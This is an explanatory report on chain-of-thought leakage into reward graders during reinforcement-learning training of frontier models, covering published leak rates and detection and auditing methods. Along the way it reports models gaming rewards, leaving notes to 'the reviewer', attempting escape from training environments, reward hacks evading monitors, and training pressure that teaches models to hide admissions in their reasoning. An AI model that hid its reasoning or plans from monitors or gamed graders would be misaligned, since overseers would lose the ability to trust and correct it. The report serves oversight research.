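Anthropic published a figure below 0.01% with the model in February and a figure of 0.2% six months later, a more than twentyfold increase. The first figure covered one error, while the second covers the leakage Anthropic had found by the summer, presumably including the error disclosed in April. The increase therefore does not mean that Anthropic miscounted in February, but it is the most relevant precedent for a new model whose system card lists a tiny exposure or none.

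In an appendix, Redwood makes a smaller mistake by referring to "the 8% of environments that were buggy", when Anthropic's figure is a share of episodes. A developer can run one environment thousands of times and another only a few dozen times, so the share of environments that were faulty could be well above or below 8%.

### Comparing rates between models

Mythos Preview has the highest percentage in the table and Opus 4.6 the lowest. Ranking models this way is reasonable within the August rows, since Anthropic used one description for all of them, but comparing Anthropic's rates with OpenAI's is much less safe. OpenAI's 1.5% counts the use of a language-model grader that could read the reasoning, while Anthropic's rates may include simple scripts that received the reasoning and ignored it. A model with a lower rate could therefore have had more episodes in which the reasoning affected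 the reward.

Each attempt also counts as one episode regardless of length, though an agent working through a spreadsheet may write many times as much reasoning as a model answering one science question. Two of the three areas affected in Mythos Preview tend to involve long tasks. If those tasks were long in its training, leaked episodes contained a larger share of the model's reasoning than the episode rates of 8% or 5.1%.

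A low percentage can also represent a lot of training. OpenAI's post omitted the scale of its reinforcement learning because that information is commercially sensitive, so Redwood guessed ten trillion tokens for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the 1.5% applied to all of that training, the affected episodes would contain 150 billion tokens. Even if reading the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in only 1% of those episodes, about 1.5 billion tokens would be involved. This total is only illustrative, but it explains why Redwood did not consider a 1.5% rate reassuring in itself.

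Anthropic's April account likewise contains a percentage but no number of episodes. Without totals, nobody outside the company can tell whether reasoning leaked in more episodes of Opus 4.8's training (0.27%) than of Opus 4.6's (0.2%). If Opus 4.8 had a much longer training run, the difference in the number of affected episodes could be far larger than the difference in rates.

Timing also matters, but none of the August rates accounts for it, so two models with the same rate could have had leaked episodes at quite different stages of training. The February error involved very few samples, but Redwood thought it might still have affected behaviour because it came near the end of training, leaving less training to undo it.

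### Models missing from the table

A model's absence from the table is not evidence that its training was free of leakage. OpenAI's leak is the clearest example. Before the company scanned its old runs, informed outsiders had praised it for avoiding this problem, and its models' frank reasoning seemed to support that view.

The same caution applies to developers that do not appear in the table, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Treating missing rates as zero would make a developer that builds a good scanner and publishes the results look worse than one that never checks.

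Some of Anthropic's own models are missing as well. The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on it, notes that this was before the release of Claude Opus 5. The report also discusses Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic considers slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, but the passage on leakage that Zvi quotes gives no rate for Model 2. The rate matters even if the model stays inside the company, because Anthropic's own staff would rely on its reasoning and later models might learn from its transcripts.

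According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Counting from 14 August, the next one would be due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, and it may include more figures.

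## How leakage is detected and prevented

To look for leakage, a developer can check whether reasoning appears in the text that graders receive, which reveals exposure, or change the reasoning and see whether the reward changes, which reveals influence. Either way, it helps to store the exact input to every component of the reward with the episode's reasoning and output. Rebuilding those inputs later is less reliable because the new code may remove reasoning that the original code left in.

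### Reading a random sample of grader inputs

The simplest check is for a person to read the graders' input. Redwood Research suggests auditing 100 random samples of the exact input to reward functions and reward models.

1. Draw episodes at random from the whole training run.
2. Retrieve the input of every component that contributed to each reward. An episode scored by a test script and two language models has three inputs to read.
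3. Compare each input with the episode's reasoning, and note any reasoning that appears there.
4. Trace each leak to the code that built the input, then check other environments that use the same code.

A person can recognise leaks that a program would miss. Suppose a language model summarises the spreadsheet agent's transcript before the grader sees it, and the summary mentions that the agent made up the figure for March. The summary may share few words with the agent's original reasoning, but a careful reader would notice that the agent admitted this only in that reasoning.

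Redwood thinks the audit would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, but only if someone had clearly told the inspector that keeping reasoning away from the reward was an objective. Otherwise the inspector might see reasoning in a grader's input and assume it belonged there.

### How many episodes to read

If a share *p* of all episodes leak and the reader draws *n* of them at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one leak is

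P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of episodes that leak | Chance that 100 random episodes include a leak | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Checking a hundred episodes is more than enough to detect a leak as common as Anthropic first estimated for Mythos Preview, but is very unlikely to catch one as rare as the small error Anthropic disclosed in February. Redwood acknowledges that an audit would have had more trouble spotting the February error.

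By the same formula, if 0.1% of episodes leaked, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no leaks only 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If the true rate were 0.05%, a developer would still find at least one leak in such a sample about 78% of the time, and would then need to read more episodes to show that the rate was below 0.1%. These figures assume that the reader recognises every leak in the sample. If the reader misses some, the measured rate needs a further correction.

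The formula requires random sampling, in which every episode is equally likely to be selected and each draw is independent. Reading whatever is in a few log files doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a run has 500 environments of equal size, and 40 of them leak in every episode, for an overall rate of 8%. A random sample of 100 episodes from the whole run will almost certainly include a leak. If the reader instead picks five environments at random and reads 20 episodes from each, the chance falls to about 34%, because the 19 extra episodes from each environment only repeat the first one's result.

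A developer who knows that leaks cluster in this way can search for them more efficiently. Suppose one of the 500 environments leaks in every episode but supplies only 0.01% of the run's episodes. Reading one episode from each environment is certain to find the leak within 500 readings, whereas random sampling needs about 30,000 readings for a 95% chance of finding it.

Reading one episode per environment is not enough if the environment leaks only some of the time. The faulty filter described earlier fails only when a response is cut off mid-reasoning. A better sample would include episodes from each environment that ended in different ways, such as a normal finish, a cut-off response and a failed tool call. Redwood also suggests devoting some of the audit to especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

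If a sample is chosen by environment, the developer has to weight the results to get the overall leak rate, multiplying each environment's leak rate by its share of all episodes and adding up the results. In the last example, one environment in 500 (0.2%) leaked, but only 0.01% of episodes did.

### Searching every logged input

A program can check every episode for which the developer has kept the inputs, so finding a rare leak no longer depends on sampling the right episodes.

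1. Cut the episode's reasoning into short overlapping passages of, say, ten words.
2. Discard passages that also occur in the task, the tool results or the output, since the grader may legitimately receive them from there.
3. Search every grader input for the passages that remain.
4. Have a person confirm a few matches from each environment.

Without the second step, the program would raise a false alarm whenever the spreadsheet agent repeated a sentence from its reasoning in its closing message. But the step also leaves no passages to search for if the agent repeats all of its reasoning in the output.

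Formatting differences can hide a match, for example when one program stores line breaks as codes and another stores them as spaces, so the search should first convert both texts to a common form. Summaries and translations are harder to match. The search also fails if earlier code counts the words of the reasoning and passes only the count to a length penalty, because the reward then depends on the reasoning even though none of its text reaches the reward code.

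Redwood Research's review does not explain how OpenAI's automated scan recognises a leak, so readers cannot tell from it which kinds of leak the scan would miss.

### Planting a unique string in the reasoning

A developer can insert distinctive text into the reasoning and check where it appears, rather than searching for text the model wrote itself.

1. Take a finished episode and insert a random string, such as "zq7-marble-4418", into the reasoning. Using a finished episode means the model cannot copy the string into its output.
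2. If the model reasoned several times, put a different string in each stretch.
3. Run the episode through the scoring code that training will use.
4. Search the grader inputs, and any logs or datasets built from them, for the strings.

A match is almost certainly a leak, because the string had no other way to get there. The separate strings also help locate the fault. If a filter removes the spreadsheet agent's first stretch of reasoning but passes on the second, only the second string will reach the grader. The test needs only a few sample episodes, so a developer can run it before training begins.

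Testing with a meaningless string in sample episodes reveals only the leakage routes that those episodes take. An episode that finishes normally will not trigger a fault that affects cut-off responses. A summariser may also drop the string while keeping an admission next to it.

The search for the string can fail too. A related technique, canary strings, failed to keep some transcripts out of Anthropic's training data. Authors put these strings in documents so that developers can recognise the documents and exclude them from training. The transcripts got in partly because of the misconfigured filters mentioned earlier and partly because, according to the passage that Zvi quotes, some websites had copied the material before it carried canary strings. A developer can test the search by building one environment that leaks on purpose and confirming that the search flags it.

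### Replacing the reasoning and scoring again

All these methods detect exposure, whether or not it does harm. Redwood's test for influence, which changes only the reasoning, could work as follows.

1. Draw random episodes and save everything else that the grader judges, such as the finished spreadsheet.
2. Replace the reasoning *c* with other reasoning *c*′, leaving the task, actions and output as they were.
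3. Score both versions with the real reward code.
4. Check whether the reward changed by more than it would if the same version were scored twice.

This test can detect an effect through any route, including a summary or a word count, and a computer can run it on many episodes without anyone reading them.

The leakage this test detects depends on the replacement reasoning. In the earlier chemistry example, replacing the admission of a guess with a tidy derivation raises the mark from 0.7 to 1.0. Replacing one tidy derivation with another might change nothing, and the developer could wrongly conclude that reasoning doesn't affect the mark. An empty replacement would show whether the grader generally gives higher marks when some reasoning is present, but it might not show which kinds of reasoning raise the mark.

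Leakage is especially hard to detect when it depends on rare content. Redwood imagines a grader that lowers the score only when the model mentions power-seeking goals in its reasoning, which happens in 0.1% of the affected episodes. A random sample of 100 of those episodes would have about a 10% chance of including such a mention. The developer can instead add a sentence about power-seeking goals to the reasoning in every sampled episode, so that all 100 test whether such content changes the score. This works only for content that the developer has thought of.

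### When the grader's scores vary

If a script always gives the same score to the same input, any change in score after the swap shows that the swapped text influenced it. A prompted language model may give the same spreadsheet 0.8 on one run and 0.7 on the next, so the developer first has to measure that variation by scoring unchanged episodes twice.

Suppose a grader's repeated scores for the same input have a standard deviation of 0.1, and swapping the reasoning lowers its scores by 0.05 on average. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so one episode can't reliably reveal the drop. Over 200 episodes, the uncertainty in the average difference falls to about 0.01, which makes a drop of 0.05 easy to detect. Averaging several scores for each version of an episode also helps identify which episodes the grader treats differently.

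Averages can hide influence, though. If the new reasoning raises half the scores by 0.05 and lowers the other half by 0.05, the average change is zero. The developer should therefore also compare the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, with those that occur when the grader scores the same episodes twice.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. According to Redwood, the two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. That rules out a large effect from seeing the reasoning. But if slightly rewording the prompt changes 3% of verdicts, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison could miss an effect of reasoning on 1% of verdicts. Scoring more episodes wouldn't necessarily help, because a particular wording may make a grader consistently harsher or more lenient.

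To deal with this, Redwood suggests averaging over several prompts for both kinds of grader, then dividing the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of rewards over training. If access to the reasoning changed the reward by 0.02 and rewards had a standard deviation of 0.4, the result would be 0.05. A developer could publish that number without revealing how much training it had done. Redwood's swapping test avoids part of this problem because it changes only the reasoning and keeps the grader's instructions the same.

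### Removing reasoning before reward code runs

Detection finds leaks after someone has written the faulty code. A developer can prevent many of them by making sure that reward code never receives the reasoning unless someone specifically asks for it. The training system would label each part of an episode as the model produces it, and build the grader's input only from permitted kinds:

```
ALLOWED = {"task", "action", "tool_result", "output"}

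def grader_input(episode):
    return [part.text for part in episode.parts
            if part.kind in ALLOWED]
```

Listing the parts that may pass to the grader is safer than listing the parts to remove. If a later model produces a new kind of text, such as a private plan, and nobody updates the code, a filter that removes only parts labelled "reasoning" would pass the plan to the grader without any visible error. The function above would leave the plan out. If the grader did need the new text, its scores would probably look wrong and somebody would investigate.

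This arrangement handles several stretches of reasoning as easily as one, and the author of a new environment does not have to remember to do anything. Environments that deliberately grade reasoning, for example to check its format, would need an exception, which the developer could record and review. Anthropic has repeatedly found further leaks, which is a reason to prefer a general safeguard over repairs to individual faults.

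If the system mislabels a stretch of reasoning as output, the filter still passes it to every grader. A bug in a single shared filter can also affect every environment at once, so developers would still have reason to inspect what the filter passes on.

### Checks before and during training

Before an environment enters production training, the developer can require it to pass an automated test with planted strings and swapped reasoning. The sample episodes should include long tasks with several stretches of reasoning, responses that run out of tokens, and tools that return errors. The test should run again whenever the shared code changes, since a new chat template or model can break a working filter.

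Anthropic already reviewed environments for other faults before training, so it could add a check for leakage to that review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, for safety reasons other than leakage, and kept some paused until staff could review them manually. A developer could likewise hold back an environment that fails a leakage test.

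Redwood doubts that an audit could easily have caught the problem before the first affected model, because Anthropic may not yet have had a representative sample of its environments. But if an audit had found the larger error after Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were trained, Anthropic might have kept it out of Mythos Preview.

Scanning during training limits the damage from a leak that gets through, because the developer can pause the environment, repair it and decide whether to return to an earlier copy of the model. Scanning past runs comes too late for that, but the developer can still learn which models' reasoning to trust less and which transcripts to keep out of later training. Redwood hopes that OpenAI's detection system will prevent more leaks like those in GPT-5.4.

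A general test of monitorability cannot replace the scan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitorability evaluations during training and before deployment, and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. But OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected parts of GPT-5.4's training, so watching that score would not have revealed the leak.

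Automatic checks may become more important as AI systems do more of the work of building environments. Redwood expects these systems to do well mainly at things their own training might have checked, and to overlook faults like leakage. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on leakage, since other pressures on reasoning may matter more.

### Targets and assurances

The Benzinga story about Anthropic's 0.1% target does not specify the new controls meant to achieve it. The passage on leakage that Zvi quotes from the Risk Report mentions neither the controls nor the target. A limit on the overall average leakage rate would allow a small environment to leak in every episode, so adding a limit for each environment would be useful.

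OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In the long term, OpenAI wants that documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI cannot easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

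Such a case would naturally include an assurance that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. To make this convincing, the developer would need to define which components count as graders and state how many episodes and environments it checked. It should also report how many deliberately planted leaks the scanner found, and an outside reviewer could then plant some of its own. Redwood's review of OpenAI's earlier disclosure assessed the company's evidence about the effects of the leak but reported no test of the scanner.

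### What the checks would cost

Redwood thinks it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the larger error, and estimates that a process to "somewhat-reliably" catch faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. Both figures are an outsider's guesses, from the same speculative appendix where Redwood explains how the errors might have arisen.

Reading 100 episodes at two minutes each would take a little over three hours and would have been enough to catch a leak affecting 8% of episodes. But Anthropic's later figure for Opus 4.6 was 0.2%, and at that rate 100 random episodes would have had only an 18% chance of including a leak. A 95% chance would have required about 1,500 episodes, or 50 hours of reading. A few hours might still have been enough if the reader had sampled episodes from each environment or used a program to search the logs.

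The estimate of a couple of person-weeks is harder to check, because it depends on how many separate systems Anthropic uses to compute rewards and whether those systems already store their inputs. Even if the work took ten times as long as estimated, one person could finish it in less than half a year.

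## Why the published rates are lower bounds, and on what

A developer can count only the leaks it has found. Anthropic found more leaks after believing, in the words of the August Risk Report, that "almost all sources of CoT leakage had been removed". According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic calls its 2.7% rate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a lower bound. Zvi calls all the August rates lower bounds.

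The number of known faults has also grown. In April, Anthropic attributed the leak in Mythos Preview to a technical error. In its 31 August post, it traced accidental training on reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments, and mentioned other problems caused by messy code that had built up.

### Known and unknown sources

Call any fault that lets reasoning reach a grader a source of leakage. Let *K* be the set of episodes in which a known source leaked reasoning, and *U* the set in which an unknown source did. The number of leaked episodes is then

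|*K* ∪ *U*| = |*K*| + |*U*| − |*K* ∩ *U*|

The overlap, |*K* ∩ *U*|, is at most |*U*|, so the total is at least |*K*|. Suppose known sources leaked reasoning in 27 of 1,000 episodes, and an undiscovered source did so in 15, including five of the 27. The developer would report 2.7%, but the true rate would be 3.7%.

The gap can be large. If Anthropic's February and August figures for Opus 4.6 count comparable things, the February figure included at most a twentieth of the leakage Anthropic knew about by August.

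But the figure for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%. Reading the April figure as "at least 8% of the episodes that shaped this model" would have been wrong by Anthropic's later estimate. The inequality guarantees a lower bound only if every episode in *K* leaked and the developer divides by the right total.

The August rates cover only episodes that Anthropic trained on, so they exclude any leaks in training that was rolled back. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had started to game its rewards, including by leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. A count of all leaked episodes would include any leaks from those three days. Anthropic has not linked the rollback to the change from 8% to 5.1%.

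Dividing by too small a total can make a rate too high even if the search missed some leaks. If OpenAI's 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is a share of only part of the model's training, it is not a lower bound on the share of all training. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, suggests that Anthropic's August rates are similarly limited to "training batches where leakage occurred". The sentence Zvi quotes from the Risk Report contains no such restriction, so the blog post's wording is probably a loose paraphrase.

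### Correcting for missed leaks and false alarms

A search for leaks can miss a leaked episode or flag a clean one. Its recall, *r*, is the share of leaked episodes that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of clean episodes that it flags by mistake. If the true leakage rate is *t*, the measured rate is

*m* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

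In 1978, the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also works for leakage if the search does better than chance, meaning that *r* is greater than *f*.

Suppose a search flags 2.7% of episodes, the published rate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The recall and false-positive rates here are invented. With 60% recall and no false positives, the true rate would be 0.027 / 0.60, or 4.5%. If the search also flagged 2% of clean episodes, the true rate would be 0.007 / 0.58, or about 1.2%.

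| Invented recall | True rate with no false positives | With 1% false positives | With 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

A false-positive rate of 2% has such a large effect because nearly all the episodes are clean. If 1.2% of 100,000 episodes leaked, a search with 60% recall would catch about 720 of the 1,200 leaks but would also flag about 1,980 of the 98,800 clean episodes, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. With 60% recall, the measured 2.7% overstates the true rate whenever the false-positive rate exceeds about 1.1%.

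False positives matter even more near Anthropic's target of 0.1%. A search that wrongly flagged one clean episode in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% for a training run with no leaks. But a search with 60% recall and no false positives could produce a rate of 0.08%, apparently meeting the target, when the true rate was 0.13%.

So a measured rate is a safe lower bound only if someone confirms the flagged cases, though a random sample is enough. In the example with 2% false positives, checking a sample would show that about 27% of the flags were real. Multiplying 2.7% by 0.27 gives a confirmed rate of roughly 0.7%, which is below the true 1.2%.

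The person confirming a flag has to check the individual episode, or at least that kind of episode. Suppose an environment leaks reasoning only when a response runs out of tokens. A developer who finds the fault might count every episode from that environment, including those that finished normally, even though most of the counted episodes may not have leaked anything.

A developer can measure a scanner's recall only on leaks it knows about. Suppose a scanner finds 67.5% of the leaks that staff plant as full text, and reports a leak rate of 2.7%. Dividing by the recall gives a corrected rate of 4%. If another 3% of episodes leak only through a word count that the scanner cannot recognise, the true rate is 7%, and the scanner's overall recall is 39%. Planting more full-text leaks would make the 67.5% estimate more precise, but the corrected rate would still omit the word-count leaks.

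### What Anthropic's other checks suggest about recall

The closest public evidence on recall comes from Anthropic's checks for other faults in its training environments. Anthropic had expanded these checks from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than the review could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag.

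In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, made rewards and environments follow an agreed specification, and added safeguards against accidental training on reasoning. It also rebuilt its review process and asked environment owners to test and repair their environments. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

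Those environments were already in production, so the earlier checks had either missed their faults or not led anyone to fix them. Anthropic describes both failures. Some flawed environments escaped detection. Automated monitors correctly flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

These findings concern environment faults in general, not leakage specifically, and the 10% is a share of environments rather than episodes. A search for leaked text might do better than a search for reward hacking, since a program can look for an exact match. But it might do worse if reviewers focus on whether a task works properly, because an environment can work properly while sending reasoning to its grader.

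The dismissed warnings are the more useful evidence, because any search that relies on people to confirm its flags can fail in the same way. Suppose a scanner flags 80% of leaked episodes and reviewers accept 75% of those flags. The recall of the whole process is then 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. Confirmation makes the reported rate a sounder lower bound by removing false positives, but each real leak that a reviewer dismisses lowers it further below the true rate. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should raise recall but also lead reviewers to accept more false flags.

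In April, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not measured how well its environment review worked. It did measure the recall of a related system, which monitors episodes during training. Staff ran one of the system's main components on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the component detected about 90% of them often enough to have triggered a severe warning.

That 90% cannot be used in the formula as the recall for leaks, because it is the share of tested hacks that the monitor caught, not the share of episodes. The monitor could pass the test for a hack and still miss many examples of it. The test also covered only hacks the staff already knew about.

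Several of the missed hacks looked like ordinary work. In some, the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Leaks that look like legitimate grader input, such as a summary of what the agent did, could be similarly hard to catch.

Even a good detector catches nothing while it is switched off or misconfigured. According to the passage Zvi quotes, Anthropic was investigating a recent model's behaviour, not checking the filters, when it discovered that its transcript filters were misconfigured.

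### Missing logs

A search of past training depends on what the developer kept. Suppose a run had a million episodes, but the developer stored grader inputs for only 600,000 and found reasoning in 16,200 of those, or 2.7%. The rate for the whole run would be 1.6% if none of the other 400,000 episodes leaked, and 41.6% if all of them did.

Only the 1.6% figure is certain to be a lower bound for the whole run. A developer could defend 2.7% as an estimate if it had logged a random sample of episodes. But if an older version of the software did not store grader inputs, the missing episodes would all come from that version, which might have had different faults.

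A fault that disables a safeguard can also remove the record of the failure. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a case from the August report, unrelated to reasoning. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting intended for internal testing disabled a classifier for biological risks on conversations with contractors. The same setting turned off the classifier's logs, so Anthropic had no flags to review. It still had the roughly 133 million conversations and could scan them later with another model.

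A developer that has kept its transcripts can do something similar for leakage by rerunning the old reward code on them, if it has also kept the right version of the code and its settings.

### Sampling error

Checking every episode avoids sampling error, but the rate measured in a random sample may be above or below the true one. If a developer finds 54 leaks in 2,000 independently chosen episodes, the measured rate is 2.7%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.1% to 3.5%, so the cautious lower bound is 2.1%.

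The interval is wider if the sample contains many episodes from each environment. Suppose the developer checks 20 episodes from each of 100 randomly chosen environments of equal size, and three of the environments leak every time while the rest never do. The measured rate is 3%, but the sample counts as only 100 independent observations, so the interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Zvi quotes Anthropic's August rates as estimates without intervals, so readers can't tell from the quotation whether chance affects them.

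### Estimating unseen sources from two audits

A developer can estimate how many sources it has missed by having two teams independently audit the same training runs. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose the first audit finds 12 sources of leakage and the second finds 10, with six in common. The first audit found six of the second audit's 10 sources, so its recall appears to be 60%. If its 12 sources are 60% of the total, there are 20 sources in all. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ sources found and *b* found by both,

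*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *b* = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the audits have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 sources, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The total is at least 16, and a standard approximation puts the upper end of its 95% interval at about 25.

The method assumes that a source found by one audit is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often false, because some leaks are easier to find. Almost any auditor would notice a full chain of thought pasted into a grader's prompt but could easily overlook a length penalty that includes reasoning tokens.

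Suppose the runs have 30 sources, and ten of them work through word counts that neither audit can detect. The audits find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with six in common, and the formula still gives 20, because it estimates only the number of sources that searches of this kind can find. If both audits also tend to find the same ones among those 20, the overlap will be larger and the estimate even lower. With eight in common, the formula gives 15 sources, only one more than the 14 the audits have found. If both audits find exactly the same sources, the formula gives no remaining sources.

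The formula can also give too high a total. This happens if one team concentrates on office tasks and the other on science questions, because they will have few sources in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own area.

Audits are more informative if they use different methods on the same material. One team could read grader inputs while another swaps the reasoning and rescores episodes. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* mentions that Anthropic is adding tripwires to its graders, which presumably raise an alarm if a grader receives reasoning. Anthropic could compare the sources that trigger these alarms with those a separate search finds. Comparing an audit from before the April freeze with a later one would not work, because Anthropic rebuilt the software in between, which changed the sources.

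We cannot infer from an estimate of four unseen sources how many episodes they affect. The remaining leaks could be large, even though large leaks should be easier to find. Anthropic disclosed the error that affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples two months before it disclosed the one that affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes.

### Exposed episodes and influenced rewards

The published rates measure exposure, and a lower bound on exposure does not provide a lower bound on influence.

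Suppose a developer finds 27 exposed episodes in 1,000 and reports an exposure rate of 2.7%. In 20 of them, a script received the reasoning but read only the final number. In the other seven, the reasoning changed the score that a language model gave, so the known influence rate is 0.7%. But if the search missed another 30 exposed episodes, and reasoning changed the reward in every one, the true influence rate is 3.7%. The reported 2.7% could therefore be higher or lower than the true influence rate.

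The true exposure rate is an upper limit on influence, since a grader cannot respond directly to reasoning it never receives. But developers know only a lower bound on that rate.

Anthropic's statement that the exposed reasoning influenced the training signal is evidence that the influence rate was above zero. To estimate the rate, Anthropic could replace the reasoning in a random sample of known leaked episodes and rescore them. If the reward changed in 30 of 200 episodes for a model with a 2.7% exposure rate, the influence rate from known leaks would be 15% of 2.7%, or about 0.4%. Sampling error aside, this would be a lower bound, because other replacement texts might have changed more rewards and some leaks might remain undiscovered.

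For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's comparison of graders sets an upper limit on influence instead. In the case that Redwood Research imagines, where a grader penalises only mentions of power-seeking goals, reasoning would change the reward in 0.1% of the 1.5% of exposed episodes. That is 15 episodes in a million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a slip in the multiplication.)

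The exposure rate would then be a thousand times the influence rate. Redwood still thinks that such a small fraction of episodes might have taught the model to stop mentioning such goals, because the training run was probably very large. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

### Pressure from filtered training data

Even a complete count of leaks would miss pressure on the chain of thought that does not come through a reward. The clearest case is Anthropic's fine-tuning data, which the company filters using its reinforcement learning monitors. For Mythos Preview, some of these filters could read the reasoning.

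This kind of filter stops the new model from imitating bad behaviour. But a filter that reads reasoning tends to catch misbehaviour more often when the model admits it. Suppose a dataset contains 100 transcripts in which an earlier model cheated, and the model admitted this in its reasoning in 60 of them. The filter catches 54 of those 60 because of the admission, and 12 of the other 40 because the actions revealed the cheating.

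The remaining data contains 34 examples of cheating instead of 100, which is an improvement. But only six of the 34 include an admission in the reasoning, so the share of cheating that the model admits has fallen from 60% to 18%. A new model that learns to imitate these transcripts is therefore trained on less cheating, but most of it is unadmitted. No grader has given a reward, so a contamination rate for reinforcement learning doesn't include this effect.

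A filter that reads only actions and outputs would avoid selecting directly on the reasoning, but it would miss more of the cheating. If it caught 30 of every 100 cheating transcripts, at the same rate whether or not the model had admitted anything, the data would keep 42 transcripts with an admission and 28 without. This would preserve the original proportion of admissions, but the developer would train on about twice as many examples of cheating as with a filter that also reads the reasoning.

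### Reasoning inherited from earlier models

Models trained on earlier models' transcripts can pick up habits that leakage created. If a leak teaches one model to leave guesses out of its reasoning, and the developer trains the next model on that model's transcripts, the second model could learn the habit even if its own leakage rate is zero. That rate would be accurate for the second model's own reinforcement learning but would not include the pressure that reached its reasoning through the transcripts.

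Anthropic has described this kind of inherited pressure for Mythos Preview, and Redwood reports that OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes models on earlier models' outputs. Redwood adds that OpenAI staff may find it very hard to identify in retrospect any effects on those earlier models' reasoning.

Zvi concludes that the leaks permanently reduce how far anyone can rely on the reasoning of Anthropic's future models, even if the company has fixed every fault. That is plausible if each model keeps learning from the last, but "permanently" may be too strong. A developer could exclude transcripts from affected models, if it knows which models had leaks, or go back to older models, though those may have their own problems.

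A commenter on Redwood's review also suggests that fine-tuning on reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the earlier model reasoned openly. The commenter is unsure how much this matters. Without such fine-tuning, the model might instead base its reasoning on the style of ordinary answers, which may be no more faithful.

### Pressure from training on outputs

Training that scores only outputs can spill over into reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy environments in which penalising a model for mentioning something in its output also made it leave that out of its reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that spillover and inheritance each had a larger effect on how easily observers can monitor GPT-5.4 than the accidental grading of a small share of reasoning did.

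Some training methods also apply pressure to every token. A KL penalty, for example, discourages a model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and it can apply to the reasoning as well as the output. Golechha, Black and Bloom, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Only the model trained with the penalty reasoned unfaithfully about its cheating. Two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference. But if no grader saw the reasoning, a leak count would be zero for both runs and would miss any effect of the penalty.

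Monitoring during training could also put pressure on the chain of thought. After the security incidents of July 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to catch models trying to escape from their training environments. If a classifier like this read the model's reasoning, and the model got less reward when the classifier ended an episode early, the model could get more reward by hiding its plans. Anthropic modified its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

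These pressures have no common unit, so a developer cannot add them to a leakage rate to get a total. They can also work in opposite directions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added environments that start after the model appears to have done something wrong, and reward it for admitting the problem and not making it worse. If this training also made the model's reasoning more candid, it could offset some of the pressure from a leak that discouraged candour.

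## What a leaked reward teaches a model: the theory

A leaked reward updates a model by the same rule as any other reward. That rule explains which reasoning a leak favours and why a small leak can have a large or a negligible effect.

### The policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning for language models builds on the policy gradient, a rule that changes the model's weights in the direction that raises its average reward:

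∇J = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(*c*, *y* | *x*)]

- J is the model's average reward on task *x*.
- ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest.
- E is an average over the attempts the model might make.
- R is the reward for one attempt.
- b is a baseline, such as the average reward, which reduces random variation without changing the average update.
- π(*c*, *y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes reasoning *c* and then output *y*.

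*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) starts from the same identity and shows that subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, matches this rule up to a constant factor.

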